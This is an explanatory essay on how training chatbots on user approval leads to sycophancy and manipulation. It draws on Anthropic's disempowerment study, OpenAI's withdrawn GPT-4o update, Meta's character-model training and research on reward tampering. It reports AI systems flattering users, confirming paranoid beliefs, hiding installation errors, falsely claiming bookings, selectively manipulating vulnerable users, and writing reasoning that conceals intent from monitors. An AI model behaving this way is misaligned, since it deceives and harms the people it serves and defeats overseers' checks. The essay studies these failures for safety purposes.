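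The study used 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of distortion. Anthropic gives the example of a user who fears a rare disease because of some common symptoms. The grade is "none" if Claude says that many conditions share those symptoms and recommends seeing a doctor, and "severe" if it confirms the diagnosis without caveats.

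When the potential for harm was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or writing that they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | about 0.05% | none found |
| Action | about 0.02% | 0.018% |

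The right-hand column also covers conversations with moderate potential, so it isn't a subset of the middle one. The rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The rates also vary by topic. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

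In the worst cases of reality distortion, Claude rarely invented false claims outright. More often, a user brought a suspicion, Claude emphatically confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. In one group of conversations, users described ordinary glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude agreed.

The researchers think their count of actual harm is probably a lower bound. Some users may act on bad advice without realising it was bad. Others may regret the result but never return to the same conversation to say so, and the analysis looked at each conversation separately. The man with the tablets would not have been counted, because he wrote nothing after his thanks.

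That argument covers the harm the method misses, but the classifier can also flag harmless conversations, and at these rates a few false alarms matter a great deal. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 4,000, about half of the 0.048% would be false alarms. The reported accuracy is not much reassurance. More than 95% of the classifier's grades fell within one level of a human's grade, but on a four-level scale a classifier that always answered "mild" would meet that standard for every conversation that wasn't severe. The researchers warn against reading the figures as precise estimates.

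### How users rated these conversations

To study ratings, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This was true of all three kinds of distortion and consistent across topics.

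When conversations showed signs of actual harm, their ratings depended on the type of harm. Those with signs of action or value judgement distortion got far fewer thumbs-up than average, while those with signs of reality distortion still got more than average.

The delay and the difficulty of checking would together explain this split. A person who sends an ex-partner a message that Claude wrote may learn the same evening that it went badly, and some users came back to write things like "I regretted it instantly". A person who has come to believe in a conspiracy gets no such signal. Most users in that group kept believing, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes, so ratings are least useful for detecting the most successful deception.

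The low ratings for actual action distortion are only limited evidence that users mark down answers that harm them. The classifier often recognised this harm by the user's regret, so it was bound to find unhappy users. The sample also leaves out people who regretted a message and never came back. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

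Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Some of the rise came from users bringing up riskier topics more often, but the share also rose within those topics. The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or the people who rate may have changed. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, users may also complain about mistakes less, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample. A company tracking only this figure could not tell whether its model had become worse or different people were rating it.

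### What a reward model does with such answers

The researchers also tested whether a reward model, which they call a preference model, rates answers the way users do. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each. They then picked the answer the reward model scored highest from a growing number of candidates, which imitates increasingly strong training.

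The share of disempowering answers hardly changed. This reward model had been trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it did not strongly favour disempowering ones the way raw user ratings would suggest. But it did not discourage them either, so training on its scores would probably neither reduce nor worsen the problem.

### Three objections

Most ratings track quality. Software development accounts for about 40% of Claude's conversations, and there users can usually see whether an answer works. Sycophancy also doesn't always do damage. In a second experiment by Naveed and Fain, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions of the assistant, and the finished emails were about equally good whichever version they used. These are good reasons to keep using ratings. They limit the finding to subjects such as relationships, health and personal beliefs,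 but they don't weaken it there.

Selection bias affects these ratings too, and Anthropic expects users to single out conversations that went notably well or notably badly. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to how Claude's users in general feel about disempowering conversations, and their trend over time is almost impossible to interpret. The bias matters less for the experiments, where the researchers asked every participant for a judgement. Selection bias also doesn't make the ratings any safer to train on, because the model learns from the people who rate, whether or not they are representative.

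The hardest objection is that a classifier may label an answer harmful when the user wanted it for good reason. In one of the artificial conversations, a tired person with a report due that afternoon has not eaten by one o'clock and asks the AI to "just decide for me". One answer tells them to eat, take ten minutes off and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to them. The grader marked the first answer as supporting disempowerment, but the reward model scored it far higher than the second, at 0.84 against −0.14, and many people would also prefer it.

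The researchers acknowledge that the ratings might reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and that deferring to someone, as patients do with doctors, is not harmful in itself. They also found that their grader sometimes graded answers with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase like "but you know best".

A letter to *Science* by a reader named Meng raised a similar challenge to Cheng and colleagues' finding that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In their response, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), they defended the comparison but conceded that no single human standard is right for every role an AI plays. They had compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the conflict, and they left open whether close friends would have answered differently.

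This objection considerably weakens the figures for potential action and value judgement distortion, which depend on a guess about what users would choose on reflection. It barely weakens the figures for reality distortion, because nobody who asks whether their family is spying on them wants to be told so if it is false, even if they are grateful for the answer. The objection also doesn't apply to the users who wrote that they regretted sending Claude's messages, since they made that judgement themselves.

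## What happened when companies trained chatbots on their users' ratings?

OpenAI and Meta have each described how training a chatbot to please users went wrong. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Meta trained a version of its character chatbots that scored very high on the company's reward model, but people chatted with it slightly less.

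### A new reward signal for ChatGPT

OpenAI usually builds an update by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them in one model. The April 2025 update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. One of these changes was a reward signal calculated from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that in combination they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company did not publish the weights, but invented ones show how this can happen. Suppose training pushes up the sum

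total reward = primary score + w × thumbs score

and a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal. A flattering reply scores 0.4 and 0.9. If w is 0.5, the candid reply wins by 0.95 to 0.85. If w is 1, the flattering reply wins by 1.3 to 1.2, although nobody has touched the primary signal.

The flattering reply can also score higher without an increase in w. Suppose w stays at 0.5 and another change, perhaps involving memory, adds 0.15 to the flattering reply's total. The candid reply would still lead by 0.15 with that change alone and by 0.1 with the thumbs signal alone, but with both, the flattering reply would lead by 0.05. Engineers who tested the changes one at a time would find nothing wrong with either. Reinforcement learning can then turn a small lead into a large change in behaviour.

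OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a blunter one in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They write that the teams who examined the update concluded they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

The thumbs signal also added to older uses of feedback. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena,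 a public website where people pick the answer they prefer from two models. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them because users liked the results.

### The checks before release

The update's results generally looked good on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions covering areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. Safety evaluations can block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users rather than ordinary ones, such as people who want an opinion on their business plan.

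OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them down to a handful by their scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave already discouraged it. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made this research part of the release process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

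That left what OpenAI calls the "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model to see how it feels to use. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off and some were more concerned about its tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users, and had opened a discussion channel about its sycophancy. If they are right, the company had identified the problem before the launch and went ahead anyway.

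The accounts agree that OpenAI's managers went ahead with the launch because the figures from users were good, even though their own testers had unfavourable opinions.

### The rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and completed it on Friday. Complaints started right away. One user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

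OpenAI took only three days to act, but the version it restored, a late-March update called GG, was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic.

In March, Altman and other company leaders had already received a series of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. A milder form of the fault had therefore reached users about a month before OpenAI withdrew anything, and some of the people who wrote in about it were praising ChatGPT.

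### Why the A/B test could not catch the fault

Because an A/B test assigns users at random, any difference between the two groups' ratings must, apart from chance, come from the new version. But the test can't show what produced the difference. The change in approval has at least two parts:

change in approval = effect of better answers + effect of more flattery

An A/B test of ratings measures only the combined effect of accuracy and flattery. If approval rises by two points, the company can't tell whether the model has become more accurate or more flattering, however many users it tests. OpenAI had also just trained the model to earn better thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it could expect good ratings whether or not the answers had improved.

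Using the test to choose between candidates made this worse. If five versions are equally capable but differ slightly in how much they flatter, and flattery raises approval, the test will tend to pick the most flattering one, even if nobody used ratings in training. OpenAI let user approval influence the model twice, through the reward signal and through the choice of HH.

The comparison group was another weakness. If those users had GG, the default at the time, the test compared two flattering versions and could detect only the increase in flattery.

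It is less obvious why users complained so soon after the launch when the A/B testers had been content. Perhaps it was because each tester saw only their own conversations. A user might believe ChatGPT's praise for their business idea until they see screenshots of it praising other people's. The people who complained in public were also OpenAI's most vocal users, who may notice a change in the model sooner than others. The written complaints gave a more accurate picture of the model than the ratings did, although both came from users.

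The experiment itself was sound. OpenAI could have kept the same two groups and had graders check a sample of each group's answers for flattery. It did something very similar before releasing its next major model.

### What OpenAI has changed since

After the incident, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try an update early.

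In its first statement, the company had admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help with advice that people come to regret, but it would do little for somebody who remains happy with a false belief.

The most concrete change came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring the model's answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using that score as a reward signal, which helps counter the influence of user approval on training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. OpenAI also found that, in a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

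Those figures call for some caution, because OpenAI may have repeated its earlier mistake in a new form. If it used the same sycophancy score to train the model and to check it, the model could have learned to avoid only the flattery the grader detects and kept subtler kinds. Studies from outside the company help here, and Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* (October 2026) mentions two. Researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possibly delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence.

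OpenAI has also begun to estimate, before release, how often a model will produce forbidden content, such as hate speech or sexual material involving minors. According to its system card for GPT-5.5, it does this with samples of past user traffic stripped of identifying details. This check doesn't rely on users' ratings. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI says that such estimates could predict whether the true rates would rise very significantly, so they might miss a smaller increase. They also don't cover most flattery, because it isn't forbidden content.

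It is harder to tell how much user feedback now influences training. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it has "changed how we use feedback" and cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people get what they came for. It also says it tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. HH had done well in its A/B test partly because users came back to it daily.

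Many users found GPT-5 cold and disliked it, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, the report reposted by Low described another memo, in which Altman called for "better use of user signals". OpenAI replied that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and said it had adjusted its training to keep feedback from becoming too powerful.

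Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took account of people who missed GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that it let users choose a friendlier tone. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o despite protests from a small group of devoted users. At least 13 lawsuits allege that the model caused harm. The company seems to have made its models less sycophantic, even as its managers pressed for more of the user approval that had caused the problem.

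### Meta's models of its users' reactions

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how the company trained 15 versions of the underlying model between January 2024 and April 2025. The main reward model learned from trained annotators, who compared pairs of responses and chose the more engaging one.

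The team also built "user signal models", each of which predicted whether a response in a conversation would get a particular reaction from the user. The reactions were continuing the chat within ten minutes, leaving a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and writing a comment. In a small study, the models for thumbs-up and for continuing the chat largely agreed with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. But Nie and colleagues found four biases in what the signal models had learned.

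**Delayed feedback.** Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, but they did react to the concrete answer that followed, so the models trained on thumbs ratings scored long answers above questions. A careful reply to the man with the blood pressure tablets would have begun by asking whether his readings were normal because of the tablets, and such a model would have given that question a lower score.

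The ratings had an ending bias. People tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and phrases like "have a good night" are common, so the models learned to reward them. Nie and colleagues say this reproduced the sycophancy problem in ChatGPT.

The balance of positive and negative reactions differed a lot between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. If 90% of ratings were positive in role-play and 20% in image generation, with the same number of ratings for each use, a model that only recognised the type of conversation would predict 85% of ratings correctly without judging the quality of any response.

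The models relied too much on how satisfied the user already seemed in earlier messages, so a poor reply to a cheerful user could score better than a good reply to an annoyed one.

These faults do little harm as long as the models only predict ratings. If people often press thumbs-up after "have a good night", a model that predicts this is correct, but a chatbot trained to maximise the predicted rating learns to say good night.

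Nie and colleagues therefore did not use the signal models as direct targets for reinforcement learning. They kept two, for thumbs-up and for continuing the chat, as extra scores in rejection sampling. In this method, a model generates several responses to the same message, a reward model scores them, and the company trains on the best one if its score is high enough.

Rejection sampling is gentler because it can only choose among responses that the models already produce. If a model writes a certain kind of flattering reply once in 1,000 times and the company picks the best of eight responses, replies of that kind can win at most about eight times in 1,000. Discarding the low-scoring winners can raise their share of the training data further, and the effect can build up over many rounds. Reinforcement learning has no such limit within a round, so it can keep making a rare reply more likely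 as long as the reward model scores it highly.

### Version 12

In November 2024, Meta released the twelfth version of the model, which reinforcement learning had pushed too hard towards a high reward. The sign of trouble was its win rate, which is how often the reward model prefers the new version's response to the old version's for the same message. A win rate of 50% means no change.

The table shows the win rates on conversations with real users and on internal conversations that staff and contractors held with the characters, along with the results of week-long A/B tests with users. Breadth is the share of the test period in which the average user was active. Depth is how much people used the chatbot, counting only those who used it at all.

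| Version | Win rate, user conversations | Win rate, internal conversations | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version on user conversations, but on internal conversations the reward model scored the old version higher. Version 12 also did poorly with real users. Depth fell slightly, with a margin of error of 2.7 points either way, whereas the previous version had raised it by 18%.

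Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. The reward model had learned from a particular set of user conversations, and training pushed the chatbot towards responses unlike any in that set, for which the scores meant little. They also found that a reward model can go out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with the annotators on 72.5% of that month's written comparisons but only 57.2% of October's. On comparisons that annotators made while chatting with a character, agreement fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is about chance.

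After version 12, the team decided to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. They also began to treat a large gap between the two rates as a warning. The evidence for the 65% ceiling is thin. Version 11 exceeded it before the rule existed and did very well with users. The team say that versions 13 to 15 kept to it, but version 14 had a rate of 68.1% on user conversations and the largest gain in breadth of any version. They may have meant the rate from a second reward model, which was 64.0% for version 14. Elsewhere in their report, they put the limit at 70%.

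The gap between the two rates looks like the better warning sign. It was 27 percentage points for version 12, 11 points for version 14 and 3 points for version 11. But with only one failure to learn from, Meta can't know how large a gap is dangerous.

Version 12 is only limited evidence against user ratings. The reward model that went wrong had learned mainly from paid annotators who followed written guidelines, and the report doesn't isolate any effect of the user signal models. Any learned reward can fail if training optimises against it hard enough. Nie and colleagues cite the failure as one reason not to optimise user signals directly, which is reasonable because thumbs ratings, with their four known biases, will probably fail sooner than careful annotations.

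### Engagement is not benefit

Meta noticed the problem with version 12 because it had trained the model to maximise a reward model's score, while its A/B test measured what people did. OpenAI used thumbs ratings for both training and testing, though its tests also included other measures of approval.

This advantage holds only for faults that make people use the chatbot less. Meta's stated goal was engagement, so a version that raised engagement by flattering lonely people would have succeeded in the same A/B test. Some flattery may have been introduced this way. The share of responses with positive sentiment rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, which Nie and colleagues describe as the chatbot becoming more uplifting and supportive. They may be right, but the main metrics they list don't include sycophancy, so it is hard to know how much of the increase was unearned agreement.

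A company can't assume that rising engagement means its users are benefiting. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. Unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them.

Meta also used classifiers to screen user messages and the model's responses, and each new version had to pass automated safety tests and a review by people who tried to make it misbehave. These safeguards look for responses that break a rule, but a warm reply that makes somebody a little more dependent on the chatbot rarely breaks one.

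### Ratings as one input among several

Neither company concluded that it should stop using feedback, and there are good reasons to keep it. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. At Meta, two of the signal models broadly agreed with trained annotators and cost little to run. Users also found problems with the April update that OpenAI's own checks had missed.

Limiting the role of ratings is difficult because popular models bring in customers, so companies are always under pressure to give user approval more weight. One person who had worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that training on user signals had produced a "wow" bump in daily users. With a figure like that, a company will usually overrule a tester who feels that the model is slightly off, unless it has agreed beforehand that such a judgement can stop a release. OpenAI says that such judgements can now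 do so. The GPT-5 episode suggests that this rule is hard to keep when users prefer the version the company considers less safe, since OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within weeks for paying users.

A company also needs to know how much weight is too much, and neither OpenAI nor Meta has published a method for finding this out. In the invented business plan example, the flattering reply wins once w passes 0.75. The engineers could find that point only by measuring flattery separately, because the thumbs ratings would keep improving as w rose, both below and above 0.75.

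## Can a model learn to shape the ratings it receives?

Training a chatbot on user approval reinforces whatever behaviour earned the approval, whether it solved the user's problem, praised them or hid a mistake. The model doesn't have to intend to manipulate anyone, because its replies vary partly by chance and training makes the higher-rated kinds more common.

The GPT-4o update flattered users in general. A chatbot could also treat users differently depending on how easily it can win their approval, since a conversation reveals much about the person who will rate it.

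### When the observed reward differs from the true one

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the problem a mathematical form. The true reward measures how well a system did by its designers' standards, and the observed reward is the number that training receives. A corruption function C connects them and can differ from one situation s to another:

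observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s)

Where nothing interferes, the observed reward equals the true reward. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The sensor then reports the maximum reward whatever the true reward is, so a robot that maximises the observed reward stays in the shower.

Suppose a chatbot can either work on the user's problem or spend its reply praising the user. The praise puts users in a generous mood, which adds 0.7 to their rating.

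| Reply | True reward | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Works on the problem | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Praises the user | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Under a simple training rule, each round multiplies the odds that the model praises the user instead of doing the work by e^(0.9 − 0.6), or about 1.35. A model that starts by praising users 1% of the time does so 80% of the time after 20 rounds. The average observed reward rises from 0.60 to 0.84, while the average true reward falls from 0.60 to 0.28. This error doesn't cancel out over many conversations, as random rating errors would, because it always favours praise.

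Everitt and colleagues also prove that the fault can't be detected from observed rewards alone. In a second world, praise might truly be worth 0.8 and work only 0.4, perhaps because the users are lonely and mostly want kind words. A different corruption function could produce the same observed rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, so the training data would be identical in both worlds. If the designers can't rule out any combination of true rewards and corruption, every learning method risks doing at least half as badly as the worst possible one. They need outside knowledge, such as situations where they have made sure the reward is accurate.

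### Rating a reply that the user did not receive

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) describes a hypothetical personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and trains on the answers. Over time, the assistant may learn to make the user easier to satisfy, for instance by encouraging a habit of giving high ratings. The paper proposes decoupled approval as a partial solution.

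Under decoupled approval, the system draws two actions independently from the same set of probabilities. It carries out one and asks the user to judge the other, and training uses only that judgement. In the chatbot example, the user's score for a proposed reply depends on their mood, which depends on the reply they actually received:

| Reply the user received | Score for a proposal to work on the problem | Score for a proposal to praise the user |
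|---|---|---|
| Worked on the problem | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Praised the user | 1.3 | 0.9 |

In both rows, working on the problem scores 0.4 higher than praise. This is its true advantage, because the generous mood raises both scores equally. Ordinary training uses only the two cells in which the user rates the response they received, 0.6 for working on the problem and 0.9 for praise, so it favours praise.

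Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D environment where agents could tamper with their feedback. Standard algorithms learned to tamper, while the decoupled algorithms avoided it and still did the task well. But a program supplied the approval and always knew which action was best, so the test doesn't show how well people would judge the actions.

The method works only if the corruption adds the same amount to every proposal, which is true of a good mood but not of a persuasive falsehood. If a chatbot asked the man with the blood pressure tablets to judge a proposed reply saying it was reasonable to stop taking them, he would like it for the same reason he liked the real reply. The method also needs a judge who can foresee an action's long-term results, and he couldn't.

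### Work that the rater cannot see

People also misjudge a system when part of its work is hidden from them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. A user who sees no errors can't be sure whether the installation worked.

Suppose the user values a working installation at 1 and a failed one at −1, and believes that an installation has an 80% chance of having worked if its log shows no errors. The user would score a clean log at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and a log with an error at −1. Whenever an installation fails, the assistant gains 1.6 points by hiding the error, so training favours hiding it.

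Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the system makes its work look better than it is. They call it overjustification when a system goes to unnecessary trouble to make a good impression, for example by filling the log with needless detail. They prove that if training on such ratings leads to behaviour worse than the best available, the system will show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

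Chatbot users often rate answers without seeing everything behind them. They can press thumbs-up on a ChatGPT answer, for example, without seeing the web pages it drew on. Lang and colleagues show that a developer who knew what raters believed about the part they couldn't see could sometimes work out their true preferences from the ratings. In other cases, several sets of preferences would still fit the ratings. Companies would also struggle to learn what millions of users believe about things those users can't see.

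### Training a chatbot on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct experiment on chatbots. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO learns from individual replies marked good or bad, so it can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly.

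In each round, the model talked to simulated users while another language model predicted how satisfied each user would be. Training with KTO then made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely, and the updated model began the next round. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the 128,000 situations that opened the conversations, across four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
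|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error they can't see | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
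| Political questions | The user's opinion shows in the question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. KTO has no dedicated method for finding new tactics, so it must have reinforced harmful replies that the model occasionally produced by chance. Google's Gemma-2 models also became much more harmful, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters.

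In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful behaviour, so it isn't surprising that the model learned it. Williams and colleagues concede that the action-advice setting was unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action had a good experience and could then rate later replies more highly. Even so, this setting comes closest to a model changing its rater, because the advice affected what the user did, which in turn affected the ratings. In the other settings, the model mostly exploited weaknesses that the simulated users already had. The researchers therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes to a person.

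### Harming only the vulnerable 2%

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by dividing its users into two groups. "Gameable" users approved when the chatbot supported their harmful wishes, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users came across as independent and preferred sound advice.

When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model still encouraged their harmful wishes and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Training had rewarded it for distinguishing the two groups, because encouraging an independent user's harmful wishes would have lost approval. The effect showed little sign of fading at even smaller percentages, and it held when the researchers removed the hint about gullibility from the user descriptions.

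Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to target in this way, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply. It could only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's own messages, and any memory of earlier conversations, give a model much more information about that user.

Scores on established tests of sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users, and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model. The researchers had expected standard tests to reveal the problem, since the harmful behaviour had often carried over from one setting to another. But the test questions didn't resemble messages from a vulnerable person in a therapy-like conversation, so they didn't set off the behaviour.

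Average ratings from real users would miss it too, because the vulnerable 2% are pleased with what they get.

### Safety data and a vetoing judge

In one of two attempted remedies, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into every round of training, up to 75% of the material. This did little to reduce harmful advice in therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who checked only those scores would have thought the remedy had worked.

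They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried several versions of this veto, including a five-point harm scale and training against the vetoed replies, but none was best in every setting. The veto often reduced harm. In the booking setting, however, it stopped the model from claiming false bookings but not from using subtler remarks to discourage the trip, such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

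The second behaviour is harder to detect. A traveller with a false booking will eventually find out, but one who stays home because of a remark about the weather may think the chatbot was being considerate.

In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the model still became harmful because it trained on borderline conversations that the judge let through. In the other two settings, the judge often failed to recognise the manipulation. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting flagged replies to the kinds of message used in training. Only the developer can do this, because outsiders don't have those messages.

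### Reasoning that justifies the rewarded behaviour

Developers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Williams and colleagues trained a model on therapy talk with 10% gameable users, without using written reasoning in training. They then asked the model to write out its reasoning before responding to the same user twice, described once as gullible and once as independent.

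The reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply as being for the user's own good, even in situations that the researchers had designed to make this as hard as possible to argue. Sometimes it misdescribed the user's situation to reach that conclusion. Quite often it also included plans to manipulate or deceive the user for their supposed benefit. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who find arguments for what they already want to do.

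A monitor that searched the reasoning for hostile intentions would therefore mostly find expressions of concern. This evidence comes from reading examples, and the researchers caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at its reply.

### Wrong answers that convince real people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training against a reward model built from people's judgements. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answer, and another to write computer programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from a public comparison website. The programming model was rewarded for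 passing the two easiest tests for each problem, a reward that imitated how people checked programs in a pilot study.

They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten. The last two columns show how often people accepted a wrong answer.

| Task | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
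|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained story model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed the few tests the judges wrote. Carelessness by the judges doesn't explain the result, since they put in at least as much effort after the models were trained and were paid more for correct verdicts. The models misled people far less often when the researchers rewarded true correctness.

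But the story experiments are in serious doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examined the experiments' code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never received the stories. The trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. It had no way to learn to answer correctly, so it could improve only by arguing more persuasively.

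When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They also found that the code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, but they didn't retrain the programming model. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the version with the specific reward model either.

This considerably weakens the claim that ordinary training on annotators' judgements teaches models to mislead. The experiment is still informative about cases where neither the model nor the source of its reward can check the facts. A chatbot user often can't check medical or legal advice. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they add that training on user feedback has had this effect in real products.

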